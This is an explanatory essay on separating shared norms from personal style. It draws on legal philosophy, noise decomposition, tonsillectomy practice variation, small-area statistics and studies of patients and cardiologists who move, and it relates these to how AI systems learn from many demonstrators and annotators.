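# Separating shared norms from individual style across many human demonstrators

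## When a difference between people is a matter of style and when it shows a norm

People rarely do the same task, or judge the same thing, in the same way. A group accepts some of these differences, within limits, but its members also share rules that they hold each other to. Anyone who wants to learn from many people at once has to separate the accepted differences from the shared rules. Medical researchers have studied this problem for about ninety years as practice variation. They have focused on unwarranted variation, which means differences in care that illness, patient preference and evidence do not explain. Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they train a system on the behaviour or ratings of many people.

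On a three-lane road leading to a traffic light, one driver keeps to the right, another moves left early, and a third changes lanes twice to pass a lorry, but all of them stop when the light turns red. Lane choice is a matter of style and stopping is a rule, but watching these drivers for an hour would not establish this. They all keep their eyes open without needing a rule to do so, and several of them exceed the speed limit even though it is a rule.

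### Habits, rules and expectations

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished social habits from social rules. The two look alike to an observer, since in both cases most members of a group do the same thing. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, sets out three differences Hart saw. Departing from a rule draws criticism, members of the group regard that criticism as legitimate, and they treat the pattern as a common standard, whereas people who share a habit need not know that they share it. Hart's example is the rule that men bare their heads in church. A man who accepts this rule will think he did wrong last Sunday if he forgot.

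Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. It does not require moral approval, since a judge may accept the law as a standard simply to collect a salary. A pure observer lacks this attitude. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, such an observer treats a red light only as a sign that people will stop. The observer could predict traffic well, but would see a driver who runs the light and a driver who picks an odd lane as merely unusual, and could not express that only the first did something wrong.

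The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines social norms by a conditional preference: people prefer to conform if they hold two beliefs. They believe that enough others in the group conform (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think one ought to conform and may punish those who do not (a normative expectation). A convention, such as driving on the right, needs only the empirical expectation, because each driver already wants to be where the others expect. Brushing one's teeth needs neither. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, remarks that she brushes hers whatever others do, but would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. The test is therefore whether the behaviour would change if the expectations did.

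What people do, what they think one ought to do, and what they believe others think one ought to do can differ widely. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every landlord asked in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. In the extreme case, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, a whole group keeps up a norm that most of its members privately dislike, because each assumes the others follow it out of conviction. A survey of the members' private opinions would not detect that norm.

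Hart and Bicchieri define slightly different things. Hart looks for criticism that people accept as legitimate, while Bicchieri looks for beliefs about other people. She also reserves "social norm" for informal standards, which excludes traffic law. As a working definition close to both, a norm is a standard that members of a group hold each other to, so that departing from it counts as a fault. Style is a person's stable way of acting or judging where the norms leave a choice.

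On either account, a regularity in behaviour does not establish a norm, since everyone may want the same thing. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conference paper on how robots could learn human norms, gives the example of a hot day at the beach. Many people eat ice cream and stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. The paper lists some clues to the difference. People queue in a uniform way but eat in many different ways. Queuing inconveniences the person who does it and benefits the others, and someone who pushes in gets scolded. None of these clues is always available. People who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe, and scolding is rare where nearly everyone complies.

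A norm can also exist where people behave differently. It may permit several acts, as traffic rules permit several lanes. Some people may break it. Bicchieri describes a culture in which bribing officials is common and tolerated, although the law and many people's own convictions forbid it. Or people may arrange their lives so that the norm never applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have counted few favours among the Ik, even though the norm of returning favours was why they worked at night.

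### Where a difference can come from

Suppose two driving examiners give different average marks. They may have seen different learners, in which case the difference comes from the learners rather than the examiners. One examiner may overlook faults that the other catches, which is a matter of skill or error. One may care more about smooth braking and the other about observation, a preference that the marking rules may or may not allow. One may never use the top of the scale, simply out of habit. Their test centres may have trained them differently, which would make the difference a local custom, meaning a regularity shared within one place, institution or group but not across them. The difference may also be due to chance, for example if one of them had a headache that afternoon.

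It matters why two examiners differ. Training helps an examiner who overlooks faults, but not one who sees them all and weighs them differently. Moving an examiner to another centre might change how they mark if they are following a custom, but probably not if the difference is a matter of taste. Because all of these causes can produce the same two averages, the first step in separating them is to split the marks into parts.

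### Splitting judgments into parts

The basic model is a sum:

judgment = overall mean + case + person + person-by-case interaction + occasion

The case term is how far the average of everyone's judgments of a case is above or below the overall mean. The person term is how far one person's average is above or below that mean. The interaction is a person's reaction to a specific case, beyond what their general severity and the case's general merit predict. The occasion term is whatever would change if the same person judged the same case again.

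In this invented example, three examiners watch films of the same three drives and mark each drive out of 20. The figures in brackets are what remains of each mark after subtracting the overall mean, the case term and the person term.

| Examiner | Drive A | Drive B | Drive C | Examiner's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 (+1) | 7 (−1) | 11 (0) | 8 |
| Omar | 6 (−1) | 10 (0) | 14 (+1) | 10 |
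| Lena | 9 (0) | 13 (+1) | 14 (−1) | 12 |
| Drive's mean | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

Ruth's marks average 2 points below the overall mean of 10, and the marks for drive A average 3 points below it, so the person and case terms together predict that Ruth would give drive A a 5. She gave it a 6, which leaves a residual of +1. Because all three examiners saw the same films, the cases cannot explain the gap between Ruth's average and Lena's. If each examiner had marked different learners, it would have been impossible to separate the person term from the case term.

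In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to agree, and they name the parts of this variation that depend on who is judging and when. They picture two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise is the difference in how tough the judges are on average. Pattern noise is the difference in how they rank the defendants, which arises because each judge reacts more strongly to certain offences. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from one occasion to another, such as on a tired day. Pattern noise is the least obvious of the three and, they write, in many cases the largest.

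*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the formula system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise. In the table, the average squared deviation of the examiners' means from 10 is 2.67, and the average squared remainder is 0.67. Their sum, 3.33, is also the average variance among the three marks given to each drive. The drives' means contribute another 6, for a total variance of 9.33. About 64% of the variance in these nine marks lies between drives, 29% between examiners, and 7% in the remainders. Statisticians call the share of total variance that lies between groups, such as examiners, an intraclass correlation (ICC).

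The table cannot show what caused the remainders. Ruth's +1 on drive A may mean that she is always forgiving about the kind of fault that learner made, or only that she was in a good mood when she marked the film. To find out, someone has to show her the films again. If she gives 6, 7 and 11 a second time, the remainders are a stable part of how she judges, and so are pattern noise in the narrow sense, which excludes occasion noise. If she gives 4, 9 and 11, her averages over the two rounds are 5, 8 and 11, as her severity and the merit of the drives predict, and the remainders were occasion noise. Adding more examiners and films would not settle the question, because each new mark would also combine an unknown reaction to the drive with an unknown effect of the occasion. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether two explanations could in principle be distinguished with any amount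 of the same kind of data. The second round should also be on a different day, because a bad mood that lowers a whole day's marks would otherwise look like severity.

Studies that ask people to judge the same things twice can find very different mixtures of shared and individual judgment. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated the same faces in two rounds. When they rated unfamiliar faces on gender, their first and second ratings correlated at 0.87, and ratings by different people correlated at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in the judgments was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so a good part of the disagreement was stable individual opinion. With only one round, that disagreement might have been mistaken for carelessness.

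Repeated judgments are easier to collect from software than from people. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, had three AI models from different companies each score every response three times. Differences between the responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in scores. Of the remaining third, 46% came from a model scoring the same response differently when it repeated the task, and roughly half came from differences between the models, both in overall severity and in how they scored particular responses. Taking the consensus of three scores from one model therefore addresses only about half of the noise, because all three scores reflect that model's tendencies.

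A single case judged once gives much less information. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes a 2025 study by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett of Poland's judicial exam, in which several hundred candidates sentence the same offender from the same detailed file, with their careers at stake. For one offender, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Differences in the case can't explain this disagreement, and inattention is unlikely to. But the study cannot show whether a candidate who chose prison is harsh in general, is harsh about this type of crime, or was harsh that day.

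Ratings of many different items can partly replace repeated ratings of the same one. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to 193,128 biomedical papers on H1 Connect, a site where invited scientists recommend published work with one to three stars. In the simplest model, the experts' general severity accounted for 26% of the variance and the papers for 18%. A fuller model used the tags that experts attach to papers, such as "New Finding" or "Good for Teaching", and let each expert weight the qualities behind those tags differently. It could therefore detect that an expert consistently gives more stars to novel papers, even if the expert never rated the same paper twice. In this model, experts' overall rating levels accounted for 11.5% of the variance, individual weighting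 for 49.5%, and papers and journals for 7%. Randomly shuffling the tag scores reduced the share for individual weighting to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain the 49.5%.

The 49.5% figure still needs careful interpretation. The experts chose the tags themselves, so a difference in how two people use a tag can look like a difference in what they value. The fuller model as a whole also accounts for 42% of the variance in ratings on a standard measure, which is hard to reconcile with 61% for the experts alone. The finding that the experts outweigh the papers is safer because it already holds in the simple model.

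Even a clean split does not show what each part consists of. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that a high person term may reflect a real difference in opinion or only a different use of the scale. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains* gives the example of two people who rate three pictures 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. They agree completely on which picture is best, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether the second person enjoys them more. Skill, preference, habit and local custom can all end up in the person term or in the interaction. Calling a difference "noise" also assumes that people should agree. Lena's generous marks are noise if the driving test requires examiners to agree, but if she were scoring how pleasant each ride looked, the marks would reflect her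 taste and nobody would have grounds to correct her.

The parts that people share are just as ambiguous, because anything all the examiners have in common goes into the overall mean and the case terms, whether it is a norm, a preference or a mistake. Slides from the National Academies give total error as bias² + noise², where bias is the error that everyone's judgments share on average. If all three examiners ignored the mirrors, their marks might agree perfectly and still be wrong.

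### Learning from many people at once

In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, Hart also describes two ways of teaching the rule about hats. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son to look, because this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out which parts of what his father did belong to the rule and which are just his father's way of taking off a hat.

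A demonstrator is a person or simulated agent whose behaviour an AI system observes in order to imitate it or infer its aims. Imitation learning trains the system to do what demonstrators did in similar situations. If the system simply averages drivers from the left and right lanes, it will steer along the line between them, where nobody drove. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour the reward that someone seems to be pursuing, and then lets the system pursue it too. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* argues that IRL, without further information, cannot distinguish acts that serve the person from acts that serve the community, or norms that bind everyone from norms that bind only some. After watching a classroom, for example, such a system would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking rules that in fact apply only to students. One response is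 to look for shared constraints, which are limits that apply to every demonstrator, whatever their goal.

Other methods learn from judgments. An annotator rates, ranks or labels items, such as a chatbot's answers, to produce data for training or testing. A reward model is trained on such judgments to score new outputs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If Ruth, Omar and Lena were the annotators, a reward model fitted by least squares to their marks, without their names, would learn to score the three drives 7, 10 and 13. Its score of 10 for drive B would not show that Ruth's and Lena's marks were 6 points apart.

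## Tonsillectomy: why neighbouring towns operated at different rates

The three driving examiners in the invented example all watched the same films. Doctors rarely treat the same patients, so when two doctors act differently, part of the reason may be case mix, the differences between the patients (or, in other fields, the items) they handle. Researchers first noticed how much care can depend on the doctor through tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils. It was one of the most common operations on children for about a century, and neighbouring towns had very different rates of it, although nobody could find a matching difference in illness.

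### Schoolchildren in England and New York

In 1938 the British physician J. Alison Glover published a study of tonsillectomy among schoolchildren in England and Wales. Goodman (2019), in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*, reproduces some of the local figures: 5.7 operations per 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge. The national total rose from 47,685 operations in 1923 to 110,239 in 1931, then fell to 73,259 in 1934. Goodman notes that no change in children's health accounted for the rise.

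Glover attributed the local differences to medical opinion. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) describes the theory behind many of the operations. Doctors in the early twentieth century believed that an infection in one place could cause disease anywhere in the body, and they removed tonsils to cure rheumatism, loss of appetite and bed-wetting. A doctor who held this theory could find a reason to operate on almost any child.

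The American Child Health Association's *Physical defects* (1934), an insurer-funded study of New York schoolchildren, tested the doctors more directly. Of 1,000 children aged about 11, 61% had already lost their tonsils. School doctors examined the rest and recommended the operation for nearly half of them. A second group of doctors then examined the children the first group had passed as healthy, and a third group examined those the second had passed. After the third examination, 65 children still had their tonsils and had not been recommended for the operation. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, which relies on a 1945 article by Harry Bakwin, is the source for the 61% and the 65.

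| Round | Children examined | Share recommended for surgery | Children left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 390 | 45% | about 215 |
| Second | about 215 | 46% | about 116 |
| Third | about 116 | 44% | 65 |

Some retellings give 40% for the second round, but the counts only come down to 65 if the share was about 46%.

If the doctors had shared a fixed standard for diseased tonsils and applied it accurately, the second group would have recommended surgery for almost none of the remaining children. If each doctor had applied a personal but steady threshold, the share recommended for surgery should have fallen each round as the children with the worst tonsils dropped out, but it hardly changed. Perhaps the doctors judged each child almost at random, so that passing two examinations did not make a child more likely to pass a third. Or perhaps they picked out the worse half of whatever group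 they saw, and could still have agreed perfectly about whose tonsils were worse. The association could have distinguished these explanations by mixing some of the children already recommended for surgery into the later rounds, without telling the doctors. Doctors judging at random would have selected those children no more often than the others.

### Vermont

In the late 1960s the epidemiologist John Wennberg directed a federal programme to spread medical advances across northern New England. According to Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, the researchers who first studied Vermont expected to find widespread underservice. Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn divided the state into 13 hospital service areas by grouping towns whose residents mostly used the same hospital. They used hospital records, surveys and insurance claims to add up the care each area's residents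 received. This method, small area analysis, counts an operation where the patient lives rather than where the surgeon works, so a hospital that draws patients from far away does not inflate its own town's rate.

Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, reported that neighbouring communities differed widely in resources, spending and use of services. In one Vermont town 20% of children lost their tonsils before age 15, compared with 60% in the next town, according to the Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy*. The Incidental Economist's *What the Reduction in Tonsillectomies Teaches Us About Medicine* puts the higher figure at about 70%. Vermont was small, rural and demographically uniform, so it was hard to believe that children's need for surgery differed so much. Mahar, in *Braveheart*, quotes Wennberg's description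 of tonsillectomy in 1977 as a "large-scale, uncontrolled surgical experiment".

Wennberg and colleagues showed Vermont's doctors the figures for their own areas, and reported in 1977 that tonsillectomy rates had fallen between 1969 and 1973. A change in children's throats is unlikely to explain a fall within four years, but seeing the figures may not have caused it either. Doctors elsewhere had largely given up the old infection theory by the late 1960s, which could have lowered the rates anyway. An area with an unusually high rate in one year also tends to have a lower one later, because part of the high rate was due to chance.

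Later studies found that giving doctors data on their own practice had modest effects. *Variation in medical practice* (Love, 2013) cites a review in which the median improvement in compliance with recommended practice was 5% in studies that used yes-or-no measures and 16% in those that used a continuous scale. Wennberg had taken the Vermont doctors' response to feedback as a sign that they had been uncertain when to operate. Love argues that such limited effects weaken this inference.

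Better evidence might also have reduced the differences in how often doctors operated. In 1984 a trial led by Jack Paradise tested tonsillectomy on 91 severely affected children, who had had at least seven throat infections in the past year, five in each of the past two years or three in each of the past three. According to Goodman, surgery spared them an average of 1.2 sore throats a year over three years. Guidelines in several countries adopted the trial's entry criteria as the threshold for operating.

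Van Munster and colleagues, however, reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries and found no evidence that stricter criteria had reduced the variation. Gaps of more than tenfold appeared only in the earliest publications, and two Scottish studies covering the 1960s to 1990 found roughly twofold differences. But between 2005 and 2010, rates in English local authorities ranged from 102 to 754 operations per 100,000 children. The studies used areas of different sizes, and only seven adjusted their rates for age and sex, so they cannot show precisely how the variation changed over time.

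The number of operations can fall a long way while the relative differences remain. If 60% of a town's children lose their tonsils by 15, surgeons must operate on about 4 in every 100 children each year. Goodman's figures for 2007 to 2010 ranged from 0.26 to 1.10 per 100 children in areas across Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. The highest rate was far below that of the old high-rate town but still about four times the lowest.

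### What variation means in different kinds of care

In *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, Wennberg (2002) sorts care into three categories because unwarranted variation has different causes and remedies in each.

Effective care has proven benefits and involves no serious trade-off, so virtually every eligible patient should receive it. An example is prescribing beta blockers, a heart drug, when patients leave hospital after a heart attack. Wennberg compared the regions around 50 leading American heart hospitals and found that 83% of ideal candidates received the drug in the best region and fewer than 40% in the worst. *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* (Wennberg, 2011) puts the right rate for effective care at 100% of the patients in need, so variation generally reflects underuse, with low-rate regions falling short of the norm.

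Preference-sensitive care covers conditions with two or more acceptable treatments, such as removing the lump or the whole breast in early breast cancer. The choice should belong to the patient, but Wennberg argues that in practice the doctor's opinion usually prevails. In Maine, for example, some doctors operated on enlarged prostates early to prevent later harm, while others operated only to relieve symptoms. Either approach might suit a particular patient, so a difference in rates does not show that one group of doctors was wrong. The problem is that the doctor's style settles a question that the norms leave to the patient. If well-informed patients chose for themselves, towns could still have different rates, and that variation would be warranted.

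Supply-sensitive care includes repeat visits, tests, referrals and hospital stays for people with chronic illness. Medical textbooks contain little about how often these should happen, and doctors tend to fill the appointments they have. If a region has twice as many cardiologists, its patients return after roughly half the time. Among regions whose hospitals are highly regarded for elderly care, consultations in the last six months of life ranged from under 4 to 23 per person. Wennberg observes that academic doctors find it hard to believe that local capacity affects their decisions, because they cannot see the effect. Local customs of this kind can arise without anyone choosing or even noticing them.

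Tonsillectomy for a child with fairly frequent sore throats is best classed as a preference-sensitive treatment, because the family has to weigh fewer infections against the pain and risk of surgery. The New York doctors seem to have treated it more like effective care, viewing each child who still had tonsils as a possible case of underuse.

### Measuring the variation between towns

A town with many young children will have more tonsillectomies than a town of pensioners, even if the doctors in both towns behave identically. Researchers therefore first calculate how many operations each town would have if its residents had them at the average rates for their age and sex. This is a simple form of case-mix adjustment.

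Suppose that across a region 8 in every 1,000 children under ten have the operation each year, and 2 in every 1,000 older children. The expected number of operations is then 40 + 10 = 50 in a town with 5,000 children in each age group, and 16 + 16 = 32 in a town with 2,000 younger and 8,000 older children. If the towns carry out 50 and 32 operations, the first town's crude rate is more than 50% higher, although both towns match their expected counts.

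The next task is to subtract chance. Where O is the observed number of operations in a town, E is the expected number and k is the number of towns, the systematic component of variation (SCV) is:

SCV = (1/k) [sum of (O − E)²/E² − sum of 1/E]

The first sum measures how far the towns are from their expected counts, in proportion to those counts. They would differ somewhat from these counts even if every town had the same underlying risk. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a town with 100 expected operations will often have about 10 more or fewer by chance. Chance therefore adds an average of E/E², or 1/E, to each town's term. If the towns' true risks also vary around the average with a variance of σ², each term will average σ² + 1/E. Subtracting 1/E leaves an estimate of σ².

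If four towns are each expected to have 100 operations but have 60, 90, 110 and 140, the squared differences are 1,600, 100, 100 and 1,600. Divided by the square of the expected count, 10,000, these add up to 0.34. The reciprocals of the four expected counts add up to 0.04, so the systematic component of variation (SCV) is (0.34 − 0.04)/4 = 0.075. Its square root is about 0.27, which means the towns' underlying rates typically differ by about 27% from what their populations would predict.

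If the same towns carry out 95, 100, 105 and 100 operations, the first sum is 0.005 and the SCV is about −0.009. A true variance cannot be negative, but this estimate falls below zero when the towns differ less than they usually would by chance alone. These counts therefore show no sign of variation beyond chance.

The SCV has an advantage over the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, which depends on two extreme towns and cannot be calculated if the lowest rate is zero. Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, tested several measures on 147 Spanish health areas and on simulated data. The high-low ratio was the worst at distinguishing degrees of variation, even when they excluded the most extreme areas. The SCV was one of the few measures unaffected by how common the operation was.

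Researchers often multiply the SCV by 100 and apply thresholds to the result. In the version that van Munster and colleagues use, a value under 3 means low variation, over 5 indicates differences in practice style or medical discretion, and over 10 means very high variation. On this scale, the Spanish figures were 25 for knee replacement, 11 for appendectomy and 7 for hospital admission with a broken hip. Researchers commonly use hip fracture as a benchmark for low variation because doctors have little choice about admitting these patients. Yet its score of 7 is above the supposed threshold for practice style, although it drops to 4 without the most extreme areas. The score for tonsillectomy in French children was 7.6 between 2008 and 2010. A score in this range shows that the differences between areas are larger than chance would produce, but it does not establish that doctors in those areas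 practise differently.

### Small towns and typical differences

The SCV describes a whole set of towns. Judging a single town is harder, particularly a small one. A village with 7 operations where 5 were expected is 40% above expectation, as is a town with 140 where 100 were expected, but the village's two extra operations could easily be due to chance.

Shrinkage deals with this by moving each area's estimated rate towards the overall average, and further when the area has less data. In a simple version, the area's own result gets a weight of E/(E + 1/σ²), and the average gets the rest. If σ² is 0.075, as in the example, 1/σ² is 13.3. The town's weight is then 100/113.3, or 0.88, so its estimate drops from 40% above average to 35%. The village's weight is 5/18.3, or 0.27, so its estimate drops to 11%.

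Ibáñez and colleagues recommend a related method, called empirical Bayes because it estimates the spread of the true rates from the same data. Shrunken estimates are more accurate on average but can be wrong about a particular place. If the village does have an unusually keen surgeon, shrinkage will hide much of that surgeon's effect on the rate until more operations accumulate. The method also assumes that the areas are similar enough for their average to help estimate each one's rate.

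The median odds ratio makes the variation between areas easier to picture. It compares two patients with the same recorded characteristics in two areas picked at random, dividing the odds of surgery in the higher-rate area by the odds in the lower-rate one, and takes the middle value of this ratio over all such pairs. A value of 1 means that the area makes no difference, while a value of 2 means that in half of all pairs the odds in one area are at least double those in the other.

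To calculate it, researchers fit a model that predicts each patient's log-odds of surgery from factors such as age and sex, plus a term for the area. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease* used a model of this type for back surgery in the Netherlands, with income, education and other illnesses among the patient factors. If the area terms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the difference between two random areas has standard deviation √2 × τ. Half of all such differences are larger than 0.6745 standard deviations in one direction or the other, so the formula is:

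median odds ratio = exp(0.6745 × √2 × τ) ≈ exp(0.954τ)

For a rare operation, odds and rates are almost the same, so the formula also works approximately for differences in rates. Ibáñez and colleagues' empirical Bayes variances of 0.07 for hip fracture and 0.27 for knee replacement correspond to median ratios of about 1.29 and 1.64. The median odds ratio can be compared directly with the effect of a patient's age or income on the odds of surgery, unlike an ICC, which gives a share of the variance.

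### Unmeasured illness

Two towns with the same number of ten-year-olds may have different numbers of children with tonsillitis. Adjusting for age and sex does not correct for this, and Ibáñez and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in how common a disease is. Love argues more generally that if researchers define practice variation as whatever remains after adjusting for known factors, the remainder will include everything they failed to measure, and that calling it practice style does not explain it.

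Wennberg's group looked for such hidden factors. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *modus operandi* (1984) reports that differences between the patients did not explain the variations, and Bronner and Goodman write that later searches also failed to overturn the early conclusions. Goodman also compared how many days newborns spent in special care in different regions of Texas, and the differences persisted after adjustment for the babies' health risks.

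These arguments still rely on what remains unexplained. A comparison of Boston and New Haven offers stronger evidence, because the two cities had similar populations and nearly identical overall rates of surgery. Wennberg found that residents of New Haven were more than twice as likely to have heart bypass surgery, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. If one city had been sicker overall, its residents should have had more of both operations. A difference in one disease could explain one gap, but the other gap would require a second difference. The New York study avoids this problem because successive groups of doctors examined the same children. Studies of people who move between regions also hold the patient constant.

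Illness probably still explains some of the variation. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 6.5-fold range in children's tonsillectomy rates across Australia. It accepts that populations differ in need, but argues that much of the disparity is unwarranted because differences this large are implausible among children in small areas under similar health policies.

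Even if illness explained none of the difference, a high rate would not show whether every doctor in the town operates slightly more often than average or one enthusiastic surgeon accounts for most of the excess. Love warns that health authorities often use variation between areas to justify rules for individual doctors, although the area figures contain no information about individuals. The figures also do not show what the doctors were thinking. Wennberg emphasised uncertainty about when surgery helps, whereas Mark Chassin, another health researcher, argued that doctors are often quite certain but enthusiastic about different treatments. Both accounts predict different rates in different towns.

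### When everyone agrees on the wrong rate

The SCV compares towns with their own average, so it would be zero or slightly negative if every town removed every child's tonsils. According to one published reply to *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, variation can shrink while an operation becomes more common everywhere, as happened with prostate surgery and caesarean sections in Spain, and this may reflect widespread overuse rather than improvement. The reply also gives rates of spine surgery among older people of about 43 per 10,000 in the United States and 3.4 in Spain. This more than twelvefold difference would remain even if rates were identical across all areas within each country.

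Goodman says this research aims for better care at lower cost, which does not necessarily mean less variation. For effective care, trials can establish a target that does not depend on the average rate. For tonsillectomy, a family can learn from a trial that the operation can be expected to spare a severely affected child about one sore throat a year, but families may reasonably disagree about whether that is worth an operation. The right rate for a town would then be whatever results when its families know the likely benefits and risks and choose for themselves, and it can't be calculated from existing rates.

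## What changes when people change setting: personal habit or local custom

A patient who moves from a high-spending region to a low-spending one keeps the same illnesses and wishes but gets new doctors and hospitals. If the patient's use of care falls at once to the new region's level, the places caused the difference. If it doesn't change, the difference came from the patients. Comparing the same patients before and after a move therefore controls even for unrecorded illness. The same reasoning applies to doctors, who keep their personal habits when they move but leave the local custom behind.

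### Separating the person from the place

Suppose one region spends $10,000 a year per patient and another spends $8,000. Patients who move from the first to the second use $1,000 less care a year than they did before. Their spending fell by half of the $2,000 gap between the regions, so half the gap is due to the place. The other half is due to the patients, who must on average be sicker in the higher-spending region or want more care. The movers need not be typical spenders, because only the change in their spending matters. The answer would be the same if their care cost $12,000 before the move and $11,000 after it.

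Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, estimate this split with a regression:

yᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + γⱼ + τₜ + xᵢₜβ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here y is the care that patient i uses in place j and year t, α is the patient's own effect, γ is the effect of the place and τ is the effect of the year. The x terms are controls, such as age, and ε is the remainder. If nobody moved, it would be impossible to separate α from γ, because adding $500 to a region's effect and subtracting $500 from the effect of everyone who lives there would leave every prediction unchanged. Movers make the separation possible because the same α appears with two different γs.

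Moving may itself change how much care people use. Suppose it adds $200 a year, whichever way people move. People who move to the cheaper region then use $800 less, and people who move to the expensive one use $1,200 more. Half the difference between these two changes, (1,200 + 800)/2, is again $1,000. The method can allow for an effect of moving, as long as it is the same for everyone.

The example uses dollars for simplicity, but the regression uses the logarithm of care, so effects multiply the amount of care. If one region gives 20% more care than another, it gives 20% more to both healthy and sick patients, which adds more dollars for the sick.

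### Patients who move

Finkelstein and colleagues studied Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. In 2010 it spent $14,423 per patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The researchers drew about 2.5 million patients aged 65 to 99 from a 20% sample of claims between 1998 and 2008. Of these patients, 497,097 moved once between the country's 306 hospital regions. The researchers removed regional price differences from their spending measure so that it would reflect the amount of care.

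When patients moved, their use of care jumped by about half the difference between the old region and the new one, then stayed almost flat for up to nine years. In the full regression, patients accounted for 47% of the gap between regions above and below the median, and places accounted for the rest. These shares depend on whether use is measured in logarithms or dollars. In dollars, giving every region the same mix of patients would close only 27% of the gap, perhaps because patients matter less where care is most expensive.

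The split also differs by type of care. Patients accounted for 71% of the gap in whether someone visited an emergency room during the year, but only 9% of the gap in the number of diagnostic tests. This makes sense because patients usually decide whether to go to an emergency room, while doctors order the tests.

In a separate survey of older Americans, 31% of movers wanted to be near their children and 13% gave health problems or services as their reason for moving. Health-related moves would bias the result if people whose health was getting worse tended to choose high-use regions, because the regression would count their new illness as an effect of the place. A slow decline in health should show up before the move. Finkelstein and colleagues did find a small upward trend in those years, but the results held when they used only the years just around the move. A sudden illness should produce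 a burst of care that fades, and they saw no such pattern.

It is harder to check whether a region treats newcomers the same way as lifelong residents. The regression allows movers to be sicker or healthier than non-movers, but it assumes the place affects both groups equally. If newcomers find it harder to get appointments, for example, the estimates would apply only to movers.

The patient's share may also contain old local customs. Someone who got used to frequent check-ups in Miami might go on asking for them in Minneapolis. Such a habit should wear off over the years, but use of care did not drift towards the new region's level after the first jump. The oldest patients, who had had the longest to form habits, did not adjust less than others either. Habits from early life could still be part of the patient effect, since nobody in the data was under 65.

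Data on patients who move also reveal a flaw in the usual adjustment for case mix. Doctors in regions that treat intensively order more tests and record more diagnoses, so their patients look sicker than they are. Finkelstein and colleagues tracked how patients' recorded health changed when they moved, and estimated that about half of the regional variation in recorded health comes from the place. Uncorrected health measures seemed to explain 44% to 79% of the gap in care, depending on the measure, while corrected ones explained 22% to 37%. Researchers who adjust for recorded illness may therefore remove part of the difference in practice they want to measure.

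### Doctors who move

The effect of a place on a patient includes the effect of every doctor who works there, so it cannot show whether those doctors follow a local custom or each have an intensive style of their own. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed cardiologists instead of patients. After a heart attack, a cardiologist can order an early catheterisation, which uses a thin tube threaded into the heart's arteries to locate the blockage, or can start with drugs and wait. On average, 43% of patients had the procedure within two days of admission, and rates in the middle half of regions spanned about 10 percentage points.

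The data cover 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients between 1998 and 2012, including 3,089 who moved to another region. Heart attacks suit this design because patients cannot choose among cardiologists, and the hospital usually assigns them to whoever is on call. Molitor also left each cardiologist's own patients out of the regional rates, so that nobody would seem to conform to an average just because it included their own patients.

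When cardiologists moved, their rate of using the procedure changed by about 0.65 percentage points for each point of difference between the old region's rate and the new one's. A doctor who moved from a region at 40% to one at 50% would use the procedure about 6.5 points more often. When the comparison was between hospitals instead of regions, the figure was 0.80. Cardiologists who moved to more aggressive regions had not been more aggressive than their peers before the move, so the change does not seem to come from doctors choosing places that suited them.

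These figures could be too low if a region is a poor measure of the setting a doctor works in, so Molitor also compared cardiologists in the same hospital who had come from different regions. They adopted most of the local practice but kept at least 17% of the difference between their old setting and their new one, which puts the local share at no more than 83%.

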